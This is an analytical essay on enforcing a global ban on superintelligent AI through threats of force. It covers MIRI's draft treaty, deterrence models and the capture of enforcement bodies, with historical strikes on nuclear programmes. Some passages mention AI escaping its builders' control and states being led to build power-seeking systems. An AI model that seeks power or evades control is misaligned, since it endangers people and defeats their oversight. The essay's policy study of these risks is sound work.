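# Enforcing a ban on dangerous AI by threat of force, and keeping the enforcer from being captured

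## The ban, the enforcing body and the ways it could be captured

Several leading companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Many scientists and a growing number of politicians want governments to ban it because they fear that nobody could control it and that it might kill everyone. A treaty alone would not stop a government that chose to ignore it. Some advocates therefore want other states, or an international authority, to sabotage or attack any project that breaks the ban. They hope the threat would keep most governments from trying.

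An enforcement plan has to guard against misuse of the enforcer's power as well as violations of the ban. An organisation authorised to bomb data centres might bomb a law-abiding rival, lose its aircraft to the country that hosts them, or act on intelligence that a bribed analyst has falsified.

### What a ban would prohibit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test a system for that ability before the system exists, so the treaty limits chips and the calculations they perform to train a model, both of which inspectors can count.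 The calculations are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors monitor it. Smaller runs need no permission.
- Further training of an existing model must stay under 10^23 FLOP. This covers every model older than the treaty, so a company could not simply go on enlarging the one it has.
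- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At half that speed, a common assumption for real training, they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes a hidden run of that size impractical, but only about two weeks to pass 10^22 FLOP. The limit on chips therefore helps enforce the outright prohibition but does little to prevent hidden runs in the monitored band below it.

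The ceiling is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what the draft allows. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and they chose cautious ones because nobody knows how large a training run must be to be dangerous. A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. By the estimate they use, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, so after three years a run at the ceiling would match one 27 times its size today. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

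Under one provision, any unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. To justify using force, an enforcer would therefore have to show how large the run was, but would not have to prove what the builder intended.

### Why advocates want force behind it

Arms control treaties usually survive some failures. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, and four states acquired the bomb anyway: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Most observers still credit the treaty with keeping the number down. Scher and colleagues think that a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent every such case, because a system that escaped its builders would endanger every country. They also doubt that the leading countries could delay superintelligence for long just by stopping their own work. If the United States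 stopped alone, they estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

Inspections help against secret projects. Inspectors can trace chips, watch electricity use and interview researchers, and a government that expects to be discovered may never start. But inspections don't deter a government that is willing to expel the inspectors and train banned models openly. Scher and colleagues say their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. They foresee responding to overt violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with other means of disrupting the work. Their treaty calls sabotage, seizure or attack for this purpose Protective Action.

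How soon the parties might have to use force depends on breakout time, the time a state would need to build the banned AI after deciding to violate the ban. The draft lets existing chips keep running at monitored sites, so a government that seized its own data centres would have a head start. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer the less costly option of keeping the chips running, and rely on verification and political will to compensate for the shorter breakout time. But sanctions work slowly, and a short breakout time leaves little room for them before someone has to decide whether to attack.

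### Deterrence, assurance and two kinds of strike

A threat of force can uphold a ban without being carried out, if it deters violations. Deterrence by punishment threatens losses greater than the gain from the act. For example, a state might threaten to destroy a rival's power stations if the rival trains AI above the limit. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a government decides not to fund a training run because it expects saboteurs to ruin it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme in which rival states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, relies on denial and needs no treaty.

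Either threat also needs assurance, a credible promise that nobody will attack the threatened state if it complies. A government that expects to be bombed even if it switches off its data centre has no reason to do so.

Lawyers and strategists distinguish two kinds of attack that might follow if deterrence fails. A preventive strike is aimed at a danger that is still developing. The usual example is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb. A pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an attack that is about to happen. The textbook case is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, although historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Many international lawyers accept pre-emption within narrow limits, but far fewer accept prevention.

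An attack on a data centre would almost always be preventive, because nobody can say which training run would produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that the threat "demands preemptive action", but their whole design is preventive in the strict sense, because they want to stop development long before the fatal system exists.

### Who would hold the force

The enforcing body, meaning whoever has authority to use force against a violator, could take several forms. In the simplest, states use their own national forces, and a treaty specifies when they may strike and requires the other parties to tolerate it. MIRI's draft treaty takes this form. Each party promises to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in states outside the treaty.

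A standing force would belong to an international authority, which would recruit, pay and arm its soldiers. The United Nations has never had one. Its peacekeeping is closer to a mixed arrangement, since member states lend the soldiers and the UN directs the mission. A mixed body for AI might employ its own inspectors and a small sabotage unit, and call on national air forces for anything larger.

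Every version needs a trigger rule specifying whose consent is required before anyone uses force. Disagreement over one such rule, the veto on punishment, helped defeat the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

### Misuse, defection and internal corruption

The enforcing body is captured when it comes to serve someone other than the states and peoples for whom it holds its weapons.

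Misuse occurs when people who are lawfully in command of the enforcing body use it for an improper purpose. For example, the governing council might order a strike on a data centre that has complied with every limit, because the council's leading members want to cripple a commercial rival. The orders would be formally valid, and the troops would obey them.

Defection happens when a member state, a host state or a military unit withdraws from the enforcing body or takes the body's weapons for its own use. For example, a host government might surround an airbase and keep the aircraft.

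The enforcing body can be corrupted from within while its staff appear unchanged. For example, a foreign intelligence service might pay an analyst to alter the electricity readings from a hidden site, so the inspectorate keeps certifying compliance with the ban. Blackmail, infiltration and tampering with computers are also forms of internal corruption.

Some real cases will fit more than one of these categories. A director who holds office lawfully might take money from one government and order an attack on that government's enemy. This would be misuse, because he had the authority to give the order, and internal corruption, because an outsider had bought him. How to prevent such an attack matters more than how to classify it. A trigger rule that requires several parties' consent could block his order whatever his motive, while background checks and audits might catch him before he gave it.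 Relying on only one of these protections would leave a gap.

The risks also depend on the form of the enforcing body. Under a licensing treaty, a national air force already belongs to its government, so it cannot defect to it. The main worry is that a powerful state will use the licence for its own ends. A standing force has no government behind it to abuse the licence in that way, but its bases must be on some country's territory.

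### The dispute over having a ban at all

Experts disagree widely about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at the top AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has spoken of 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, of 10 to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. These are judgements, with no record of past cases to check them against.

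The MIRI researchers think even a 10% risk settles the question, since nuclear regulators demand strict safeguards against risks hundreds of times less likely. A doubter can accept that principle and still think the true risk is far lower, because superintelligence may be well beyond present methods, or because engineers may learn to control strong systems by working on slightly weaker ones. OpenAI's position partly reflects the second view. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the company has described raising limits on AI step by step as safety techniques improve. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, goes further, arguing in an essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* that the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely and let every person direct it.

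Other critics, including the tech leaders and scholars whose warning appears in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, call the ban unenforceable and expect it to push research underground or towards less trustworthy states. This is a strong argument against a ban in one country, and MIRI's own estimate of a six-month lead supports it. MIRI concludes that the ban must be worldwide, while the critics conclude that nobody should attempt it. Under a worldwide ban, the critics' doubts about enforcement would carry more weight for research on algorithms, which needs people and comparatively little equipment, than for large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain.

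Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, verification could leak secrets, and the powers to track chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse on the last point because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This argument assumes that someone builds a superintelligence that obeys. It also does not address the enforcing body's own powers, which could be abused even if nobody ever built the banned AI.

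### The politics at the end of 2026

When MIRI published its draft, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for it did not exist. The idea of a ban has since reached parliaments. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne compared the threat to nuclear war and proposed that Britain ban superintelligence at home, then gather a coalition for a global ban. Miotti (2026), the head of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act without waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

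ControlAI also drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. It would create criminal offences and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills of this type rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill, but his government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

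In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling, and both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November elections, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is broad. It includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a lawyer could argue that some products already on sale meet it.

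Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in early December and plans to try again in January, when his side will have a Senate majority (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). That majority does not guarantee enough votes for the bill, and President Trump could veto it.

None of these proposals, as their sponsors describe them, includes force against another state. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, lists international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls as the foreign-policy tools. Browne relies on the argument that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control.

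The two governments that would lead MIRI's coalition have agreed on much less. At a Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next talks due in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might manage a notification system but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive governance.

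In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the work had begun and that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week the US had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

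At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump said that he opposed any globalist regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which is much less than a ban. No body exists to enforce a ban, and Trump's position rules out American membership in one for as long as he holds it.

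## When a threat of force deters a state from building banned AI

A threat of force deters a government from building superintelligence only if the government expects to do better by complying with the ban. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody can measure what superintelligence is worth to a government, but they show which parts of a threat matter most and how a threat that looks strong can still fail.

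### What building is worth to a government

Take a government that would gain G from success and would have to spend K on the project. Four more quantities describe the threat:

- d is the chance that someone discovers the project in time to stop it.
- e is the chance that the enforcing body then acts.
- s is the chance that its action stops the project.
- L is the loss that the action inflicts, on top of the loss of the project.

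The government faces an attack with probability d·e, and the attack ends the project with probability d·e·s. It therefore gains G with probability 1 − d·e·s, suffers L with probability d·e, and spends K in any case. On average, building is worth

(1 − d·e·s)·G − d·e·L − K

For the moment, let complying be worth zero, so that the threat works if this sum is negative.

Let G be 100, L 60 and K 10. Under a weak threat, with d = 0.8, e = 0.5 and s = 0.7, building is worth 72 − 24 − 10 = 38, and the government builds. Under a strong threat, with d = 0.9, e = 0.95 and s = 0.9, building is worth 23.05 − 51.3 − 10 = −38.25, and the government complies.

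Much of the difference comes from e, the enforcing body's willingness to act. Raising e alone to 0.95 lowers the value of building under the weak threat from +38 to −8.8, which is enough to deter the state. Better detection alone (d = 0.9) still leaves building worth +31.5, and more effective attacks alone (s = 0.9) leave it worth +30. Raising e has the largest effect partly because e started lowest and so had the most room to rise, but a real enforcing body could easily have good satellites and aircraft but a divided council.

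With these numbers, neither punishment nor denial is enough by itself, even if detection and attack are both certain. If the attack hurts the government but never stops the project, building is worth 100 − 60 − 10 = +30. If the attack stops the project nine times in ten and does no other harm, building is worth zero, and the government is indifferent. A scheme that relies on denial alone, as MAIM does, would therefore need sabotage that succeeds more than nine times in ten.

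Deterrence also depends on how much a state expects to gain from building. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for racing to superintelligence, which assumes that the first state to have it gains a decisive military advantage over all others. For a government that believes this, G might be 1,000 rather than 100. Building would then be worth about +169 even under the strong threat, and L would have to rise from 60 to roughly 258 to deter the government.

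### Making the threat believable

The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote mostly about the quantity called e here in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. A government needs no special effort to be believed when it threatens to defend its own territory, but it has to persuade others that it would fight abroad despite heavy losses.

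Bombing a foreign data centre means fighting abroad, possibly against a state with nuclear weapons, over a system that might never have worked. Advocates of the ban reply that superintelligence would threaten every homeland wherever someone built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this case in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that even a leader who disagreed would hesitate to test the United States, China, Russia and other powers if the leaders of those powers sincerely believed that their survival depended on stopping superintelligence, and said so publicly. Their threat would then be about as credible as a threat of self-defence. But it works only if the enforcing governments hold this belief and the threatened government knows that they do.

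Schelling's usual remedy for a doubtful threat was commitment. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to plan for a fight. He thought deterrence usually failed because the adversary saw a way out that the American government had left itself. The parties to a ban could remove these ways out by agreeing to act within a fixed number of days, or by letting a commander strike without further votes. This would raise e, but it would also remove the pause in which somebody might notice a false alarm or an improper order, so the enforcing body would be more dangerous if someone captured it.

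Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, his term for using a threat to make someone start or stop doing something. Compellence is harder because the side making the threat has to set a deadline, say how much compliance is enough, and take the first step. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States had warned the Soviet Union not to install weapons in Cuba, but some part of the warning was unclear or unconvincing, and the missiles arrived anyway. President Kennedy then had to get them removed, which was far more dangerous than keeping them out.

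A ban would first have to compel governments rather than deter them, because companies already train models above MIRI's ceiling. Governments would have to halt those projects and submit their chips to monitoring by a deadline, and the coalition would have to decide what to do about any government that missed it. After that, the threat would become an ordinary deterrent, and the numerical ceiling would help because governments would know which training runs were banned. The ban on research is less clear because MIRI's draft lets a technical division revise which research is prohibited as the science changes, so a government might not know what would provoke an attack.

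### The promise not to attack

The calculation so far includes no risk of attack for a state that complies. If a complying state faces a 0.5 chance of a wrongful attack, with a loss of 90, compliance is worth −45. That is worse than the −38.25 the state expects from building under the strong threat, so it builds, even though the threat against builders is as strong as before.

Deterrence fails in this example once the chance of a wrongful attack exceeds about 43%. If a wrongful attack were worth −60 to the state, the same as a justified one, a 50% chance of it would make compliance worth −30, and the threat would still deter the state.

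The example also assumes that building protects the state from the wrongful attack. If a builder that had escaped punishment still faced the same 0.5 chance of a wrongful attack, and that attack hurt it without stopping the project, building would be worth about −44.8, almost the same as complying. If the wrongful attack usually also stopped the project, complying would be better again. So an unjust enforcing body drives states to build mainly when they expect superintelligence to protect them. A government that feared the enforcing body and believed superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage would expect this protection.

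Schelling described the same problem. "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he believes that stopping will keep him from being shot. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, Schelling wrote that pain must appear to depend on the victim's behaviour. An enemy who expects to be attacked whatever he does has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and do it quickly.

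Protecting the enforcing body from capture is part of making its threat work, because capture can weaken deterrence in several ways. Misuse of the body's force makes compliance less safe. A host state that seizes its aircraft makes it less likely to attack, and any attack less likely to succeed. A bribed analyst who hides a project lowers d, the chance of detection.

Even an honest enforcing body might attack a state without conclusive evidence that it is building banned AI. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in weapons that would change the balance of power, and a rival that can attack before the weapons are ready. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the state knows that investing would bring a preventive war, so it doesn't invest and there is no war. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and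 reveal them only when they are finished. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

The rival in this model is a rational state that takes no bribes and acts only to protect itself. It may still attack an innocent state, because that state can't show that it is innocent.

A body enforcing a ban could have reason to attack on weak evidence. Suppose it values preventing superintelligence at 1,000, expects its attack to succeed, and puts the total downside of attacking at 50. It would gain by striking any site with more than a 5% chance of hiding a banned project. If its members think that everyone's life is at stake, they might strike at a much lower chance. Yudkowsky and Soares's coalition would hold that belief, so builders would have more reason to believe its threats, but innocent states would have less reason to believe its promise to leave them alone. Innocent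 states would also have less reason to trust an overwhelmingly strong coalition, because attacking them by mistake would do it little harm.

Time and transparency could both help. Schelling argued that the assurances behind a deterrent threat become more convincing with time, because each year that the other side stays back and nobody shoots confirms them. The enforcing body would have no such record at the start, when it would also be compelling states to shut projects down. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace depends on the rival being able to see what the state is doing. Inspections would therefore protect the inspected state as well as everyone else, provided they could show that it had nothing to hide.

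### Acting before the project is finished

Nuclear deterrence can rely on punishment after an attack. A state hit by nuclear weapons can still fire its surviving missiles, and fear of that retaliation keeps others from attacking.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this into a formula and compares it with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the attacker's outlay. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)·D)/π. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 if the strike has an even chance of success, and 9,100 if the chance is one in ten.

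The paper finds no equivalent of the surviving missiles in the AGI race. The winner dominates everyone else, so nobody can punish it afterwards, and if it loses control of its system, the others are ruined too. The winner escapes punishment only if its dominance is nearly complete, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this less likely than advocates of racing suppose (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025). But an enforcing body could hardly rely on their being right, so it would have to plan to act before the violator finished.

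Detection, decision and action must together take less than the breakout time. Schelling noted that a failure of deterrence is final when the forbidden act happens all at once. If the act takes time, the other side can still respond after it starts. Seizing chips, expelling inspectors and running a large data centre for months would all take time, so the enforcing body might get a second chance, as long as the process stayed slow.

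Whether training a banned AI stays slow enough for an attack to interrupt it depends on algorithms. If the AI needs 10^27 FLOP, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, and a government seizes 100,000 H100s and runs them at half speed, they perform about 5 × 10^19 operations a second and training takes about 230 days. If inspectors need 30 days to be confident of the violation, the parties 45 days to decide and the air force 10 days to strike, the attack comes after 85 days, well before training ends. If research continues for a year at the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed falls to a third, so training takes 77 days and the attack comes about a week late. After two years, training takes 26 days and ends before the inspectors are confident of the violation. Preparing the data and the site would add to each of these training times.

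Sudden advances would be worse than gradual ones. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. An improvement that large would cut training in the example from 230 days to 32. Such jumps particularly worry the MIRI researchers because steady progress would at least give warning that the treaty was becoming unstable. If progress continued for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would be enough for training, and watching data centres would no longer help.

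The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, but research is much easier to hide than large-scale training. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a project with many researchers and many chips, but they admit a few people with common hardware could work on a different approach to AI. An enforcing body is therefore least likely to find the work that would shorten breakout time the most.

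A shorter breakout time means a lower d, since d includes only discoveries that come early enough. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the rest of the strong threat stays the same, building is worth +18.75 and deterrence fails. Greater resolve can't make up for this, because building would still be worth +15 even if the enforcing body were certain to act on every discovery.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

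Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), neither number came from a technical calculation. Each government was judging how much uncertainty it could tolerate, and inspections could also be used for spying. The two governments disagreed about other things too, and the negotiations for a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, the only ones that needed intrusive inspection.

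Leaving out the tests that were hardest to verify was a reasonable compromise for a nuclear test ban, since a few undetected explosions would not have ended the world. A ban on superintelligence could not make the same compromise, at least if MIRI is right that a single failure could be fatal. The parties would have to verify the work that is easiest to hide or live with uncertainty about it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, that uncertainty is itself dangerous because it tempts some states to cheat and others to attack on suspicion.

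Daley thinks better technology could make part of this problem worse. AI tools that are good at finding violations in a data centre's records would also be good at extracting commercial and military secrets from them, so the inspected state would have more reason to restrict access. Any remaining uncertainty would give domestic opponents of the treaty a reason to demand even more assurance. He examines an agreement much milder than a ban, under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance but continue developing AI. He thinks a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to take part even in this agreement.

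Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, though they start from the same research on the conflict between transparency and secrecy. According to that research, arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't woven into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. But they argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and that superintelligence can't be part of anyone's economy yet because nobody has built it. Governments could also keep their training computers separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets.

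This seems right for large training runs under present methods. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it would be less true if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computation. Their optimism therefore depends on the research ban holding, and they don't explain how inspectors would verify compliance.

### Whether leaders need to be threatened at all

All of this assumes that some governments would want to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a well-informed government would. They accept the premise, held by those who favour racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing self-defeating. Rivals would have reason to attack a project that threatened to leave them defenceless. A system able to defeat great powers would endanger its own country if it escaped control, and even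 one that stayed under control would give the few people directing it enormous power at home.

One analysis concludes that states are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers restraint as long as it expects the others to hold back too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by building regardless of what the others do. Its illustrative payoffs give both states 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. Even quite poor inspections could provide that much confidence.

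But another example in the paper supports the opposite conclusion. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that threatens everyone. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as the catastrophe. The United States builds because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. The required confidence rises from 11% to 90% because the state in this example thinks that winning alone would probably go well, and the argument for light enforcement depends mostly on leaders not thinking that.

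Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs fall between the two. In their table, a state gets 3 points whether it races alone or both states hold back, 1 point if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, but a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back still does slightly better by racing. Their main answer is that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race, which a fixed table can't represent. They also want enforcement to change the payoffs. Even a small penalty for racing alone would make mutual restraint the best outcome for both states in this table, though each would still need to trust the other.

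Katzke and Futerman quote Yudkowsky's 2023 call to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and reply that once leaders understood the danger, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". This too is deterrence by threat of force. It lacks only a treaty that specifies who may attack and when, and commits them to spare states that comply.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that no government that understood superintelligence would build it, because its own leaders would die. They worry about leaders who get the odds wrong. They imagine one who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Leaving aside costs and threats, such a leader would build it unless he considered extinction more than 19 times as bad as success was good. They think the real odds are far worse, but the leader would act on his own estimate. They propose dealing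 with such a leader through monitoring, unmistakable warnings and, if those fail, military force.

They also cite North Korea, which has never used its nuclear weapons. This is fair evidence that reckless governments value their survival. It is less reassuring about a ban, because a ban has to stop states from building the system, and North Korea did build the bomb.

I think MIRI has the stronger argument on one point that doesn't rest on its estimate of the danger. Whether anyone builds banned AI depends on the most optimistic government able to build it. If five governments could build it and each had an independent 10% chance of badly misjudging the risk, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%. With only two such governments, the United States and China, it would be 19%. Persuasion reduces these figures, and may do more good than any amount of military force, but it is unlikely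 to reduce them to zero. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power at home as a reason for a state not to build, but a dictator who expects to control the system personally might consider it the best reason to build.

### Doubts about deterrence itself

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a threat of force may be useful but doubt that it would stay useful. Under MAIM, the proposal they discuss, algorithms and chips would keep improving. With better ways to spread training over many sites, developers would eventually no longer need big data centres. They therefore expect deterrence to slow AI down for a while rather than stop it. MIRI's research restrictions partly address this problem, if inspectors can find small research projects.

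They also worry that the milder ways of enforcing a ban would stop working first. MAIM's designers intend covert sabotage and cyberattacks to come well before missiles. But a state-backed project would have excellent security and might use many AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its own software. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. If sabotage became impossible, the enforcing side could only threaten to bomb. A state whose rival had begun hiding its work might then fire at the wrong data centre and start a nuclear war.

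s falls for every action short of war. An enforcing body might be willing to disable a cooling system but very reluctant to launch an air raid, so e would fall as well. A threat could move from the strong case towards the weak one even if nobody changed their mind about the ban.

Deterrence might also affect the AI systems that states were still allowed to have. Under MAIM, governments would want systems that could outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might encourage them to build power-seeking ones. They are unsure how large the effect would be, because states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway and deterrence would give researchers more time to work out how to keep AI under control.

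Their most serious objection is that each side may misjudge what the other believes. A government will expect an attack only if it thinks its rivals regard its project as intolerable. If its leaders see the project as an ordinary commercial model and don't realise that rivals see it as a mortal threat, they may provoke a war that everyone wanted to avoid. A treaty with a published ceiling would reduce this danger, but it would not by itself convince a sceptical government that others were ready to fight to enforce the ceiling.

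Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. They prefer international agreements with verification and penalties. Their baseline penalty is severe economic sanctions, and they note that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to hold back a major power.

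## What threats and strikes against weapons programmes have achieved

Nobody has yet attacked a data centre to stop a government from building AI, but governments have bombed, sabotaged and sanctioned each other's nuclear programmes for decades. That record is the best guide to how a state reacts when others use force to keep a technology from it. Force has mostly delayed these programmes, and in several cases it also left the attackers unable to see what the target did next.

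### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor outside Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said Saddam Hussein would have used it to make plutonium for bombs.

It is hard to say how long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, because Iraq may not have had a bomb programme at the time. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. Without the reactor, Iraqi scientists had to enrich uranium, which was a slower and more difficult route to a bomb. They wasted a great deal of effort, but ten years after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build one. Saddam had committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the nuclear centre where the reactor had stood, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation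 Opera Redux*.

Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that it might have had one with a working reactor. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and France could have cut off the fuel if anyone had noticed Iraq misusing the reactor. The programme that replaced it was much harder to detect. When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, it had two nuclear sites on its target list, and UN inspectors later found more than twenty.

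### Iraq under inspection, 1991–98

After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and kept trade sanctions in place until inspectors could confirm that it had. Iraqi officials hid equipment, moved it on lorries and lied about it. The inspectors still dismantled far more than the bombing had destroyed. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law defected, and Iraq then admitted to a much larger biological programme than it had declared. The inspectors demolished the programme's main factory the following year. Throughout the inspections, the United States threatened air strikes when Iraq blocked access.

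Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. That December the United States and Britain carried out Operation Desert Fox, four days of air and missile strikes on about 100 targets, including suspected weapons sites and the security services that had obstructed inspections. The inspectors left just before the strikes began and did not return for almost four years.

Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found that it had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stocks of banned weapons. Desert Fox therefore hit a country that had already largely disarmed, and the United States later invaded partly because nobody could prove Iraq had done so. Iraq was by then like the innocent state in Debs and Monteiro's model.

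Saddam was partly responsible, since he wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical weapons. But he also had little reason to expect a reward for proving he had none. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official policy. Iraq also complained, with some justification, that some inspectors were spying for the United States.

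### Stuxnet and the Syrian reactor

Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. The worm changed their speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. By a common estimate, it wrecked about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and early 2010.

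American officials claimed that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by up to two years. Sceptics doubt it caused much delay, because Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing through 2010. On either view, Stuxnet fell far short of the nine-in-ten success rate that denial alone required in the earlier example. One advantage over bombing was that the inspectors stayed. Much of what outsiders know about the broken centrifuges comes from inspectors watching the Iranians remove them.

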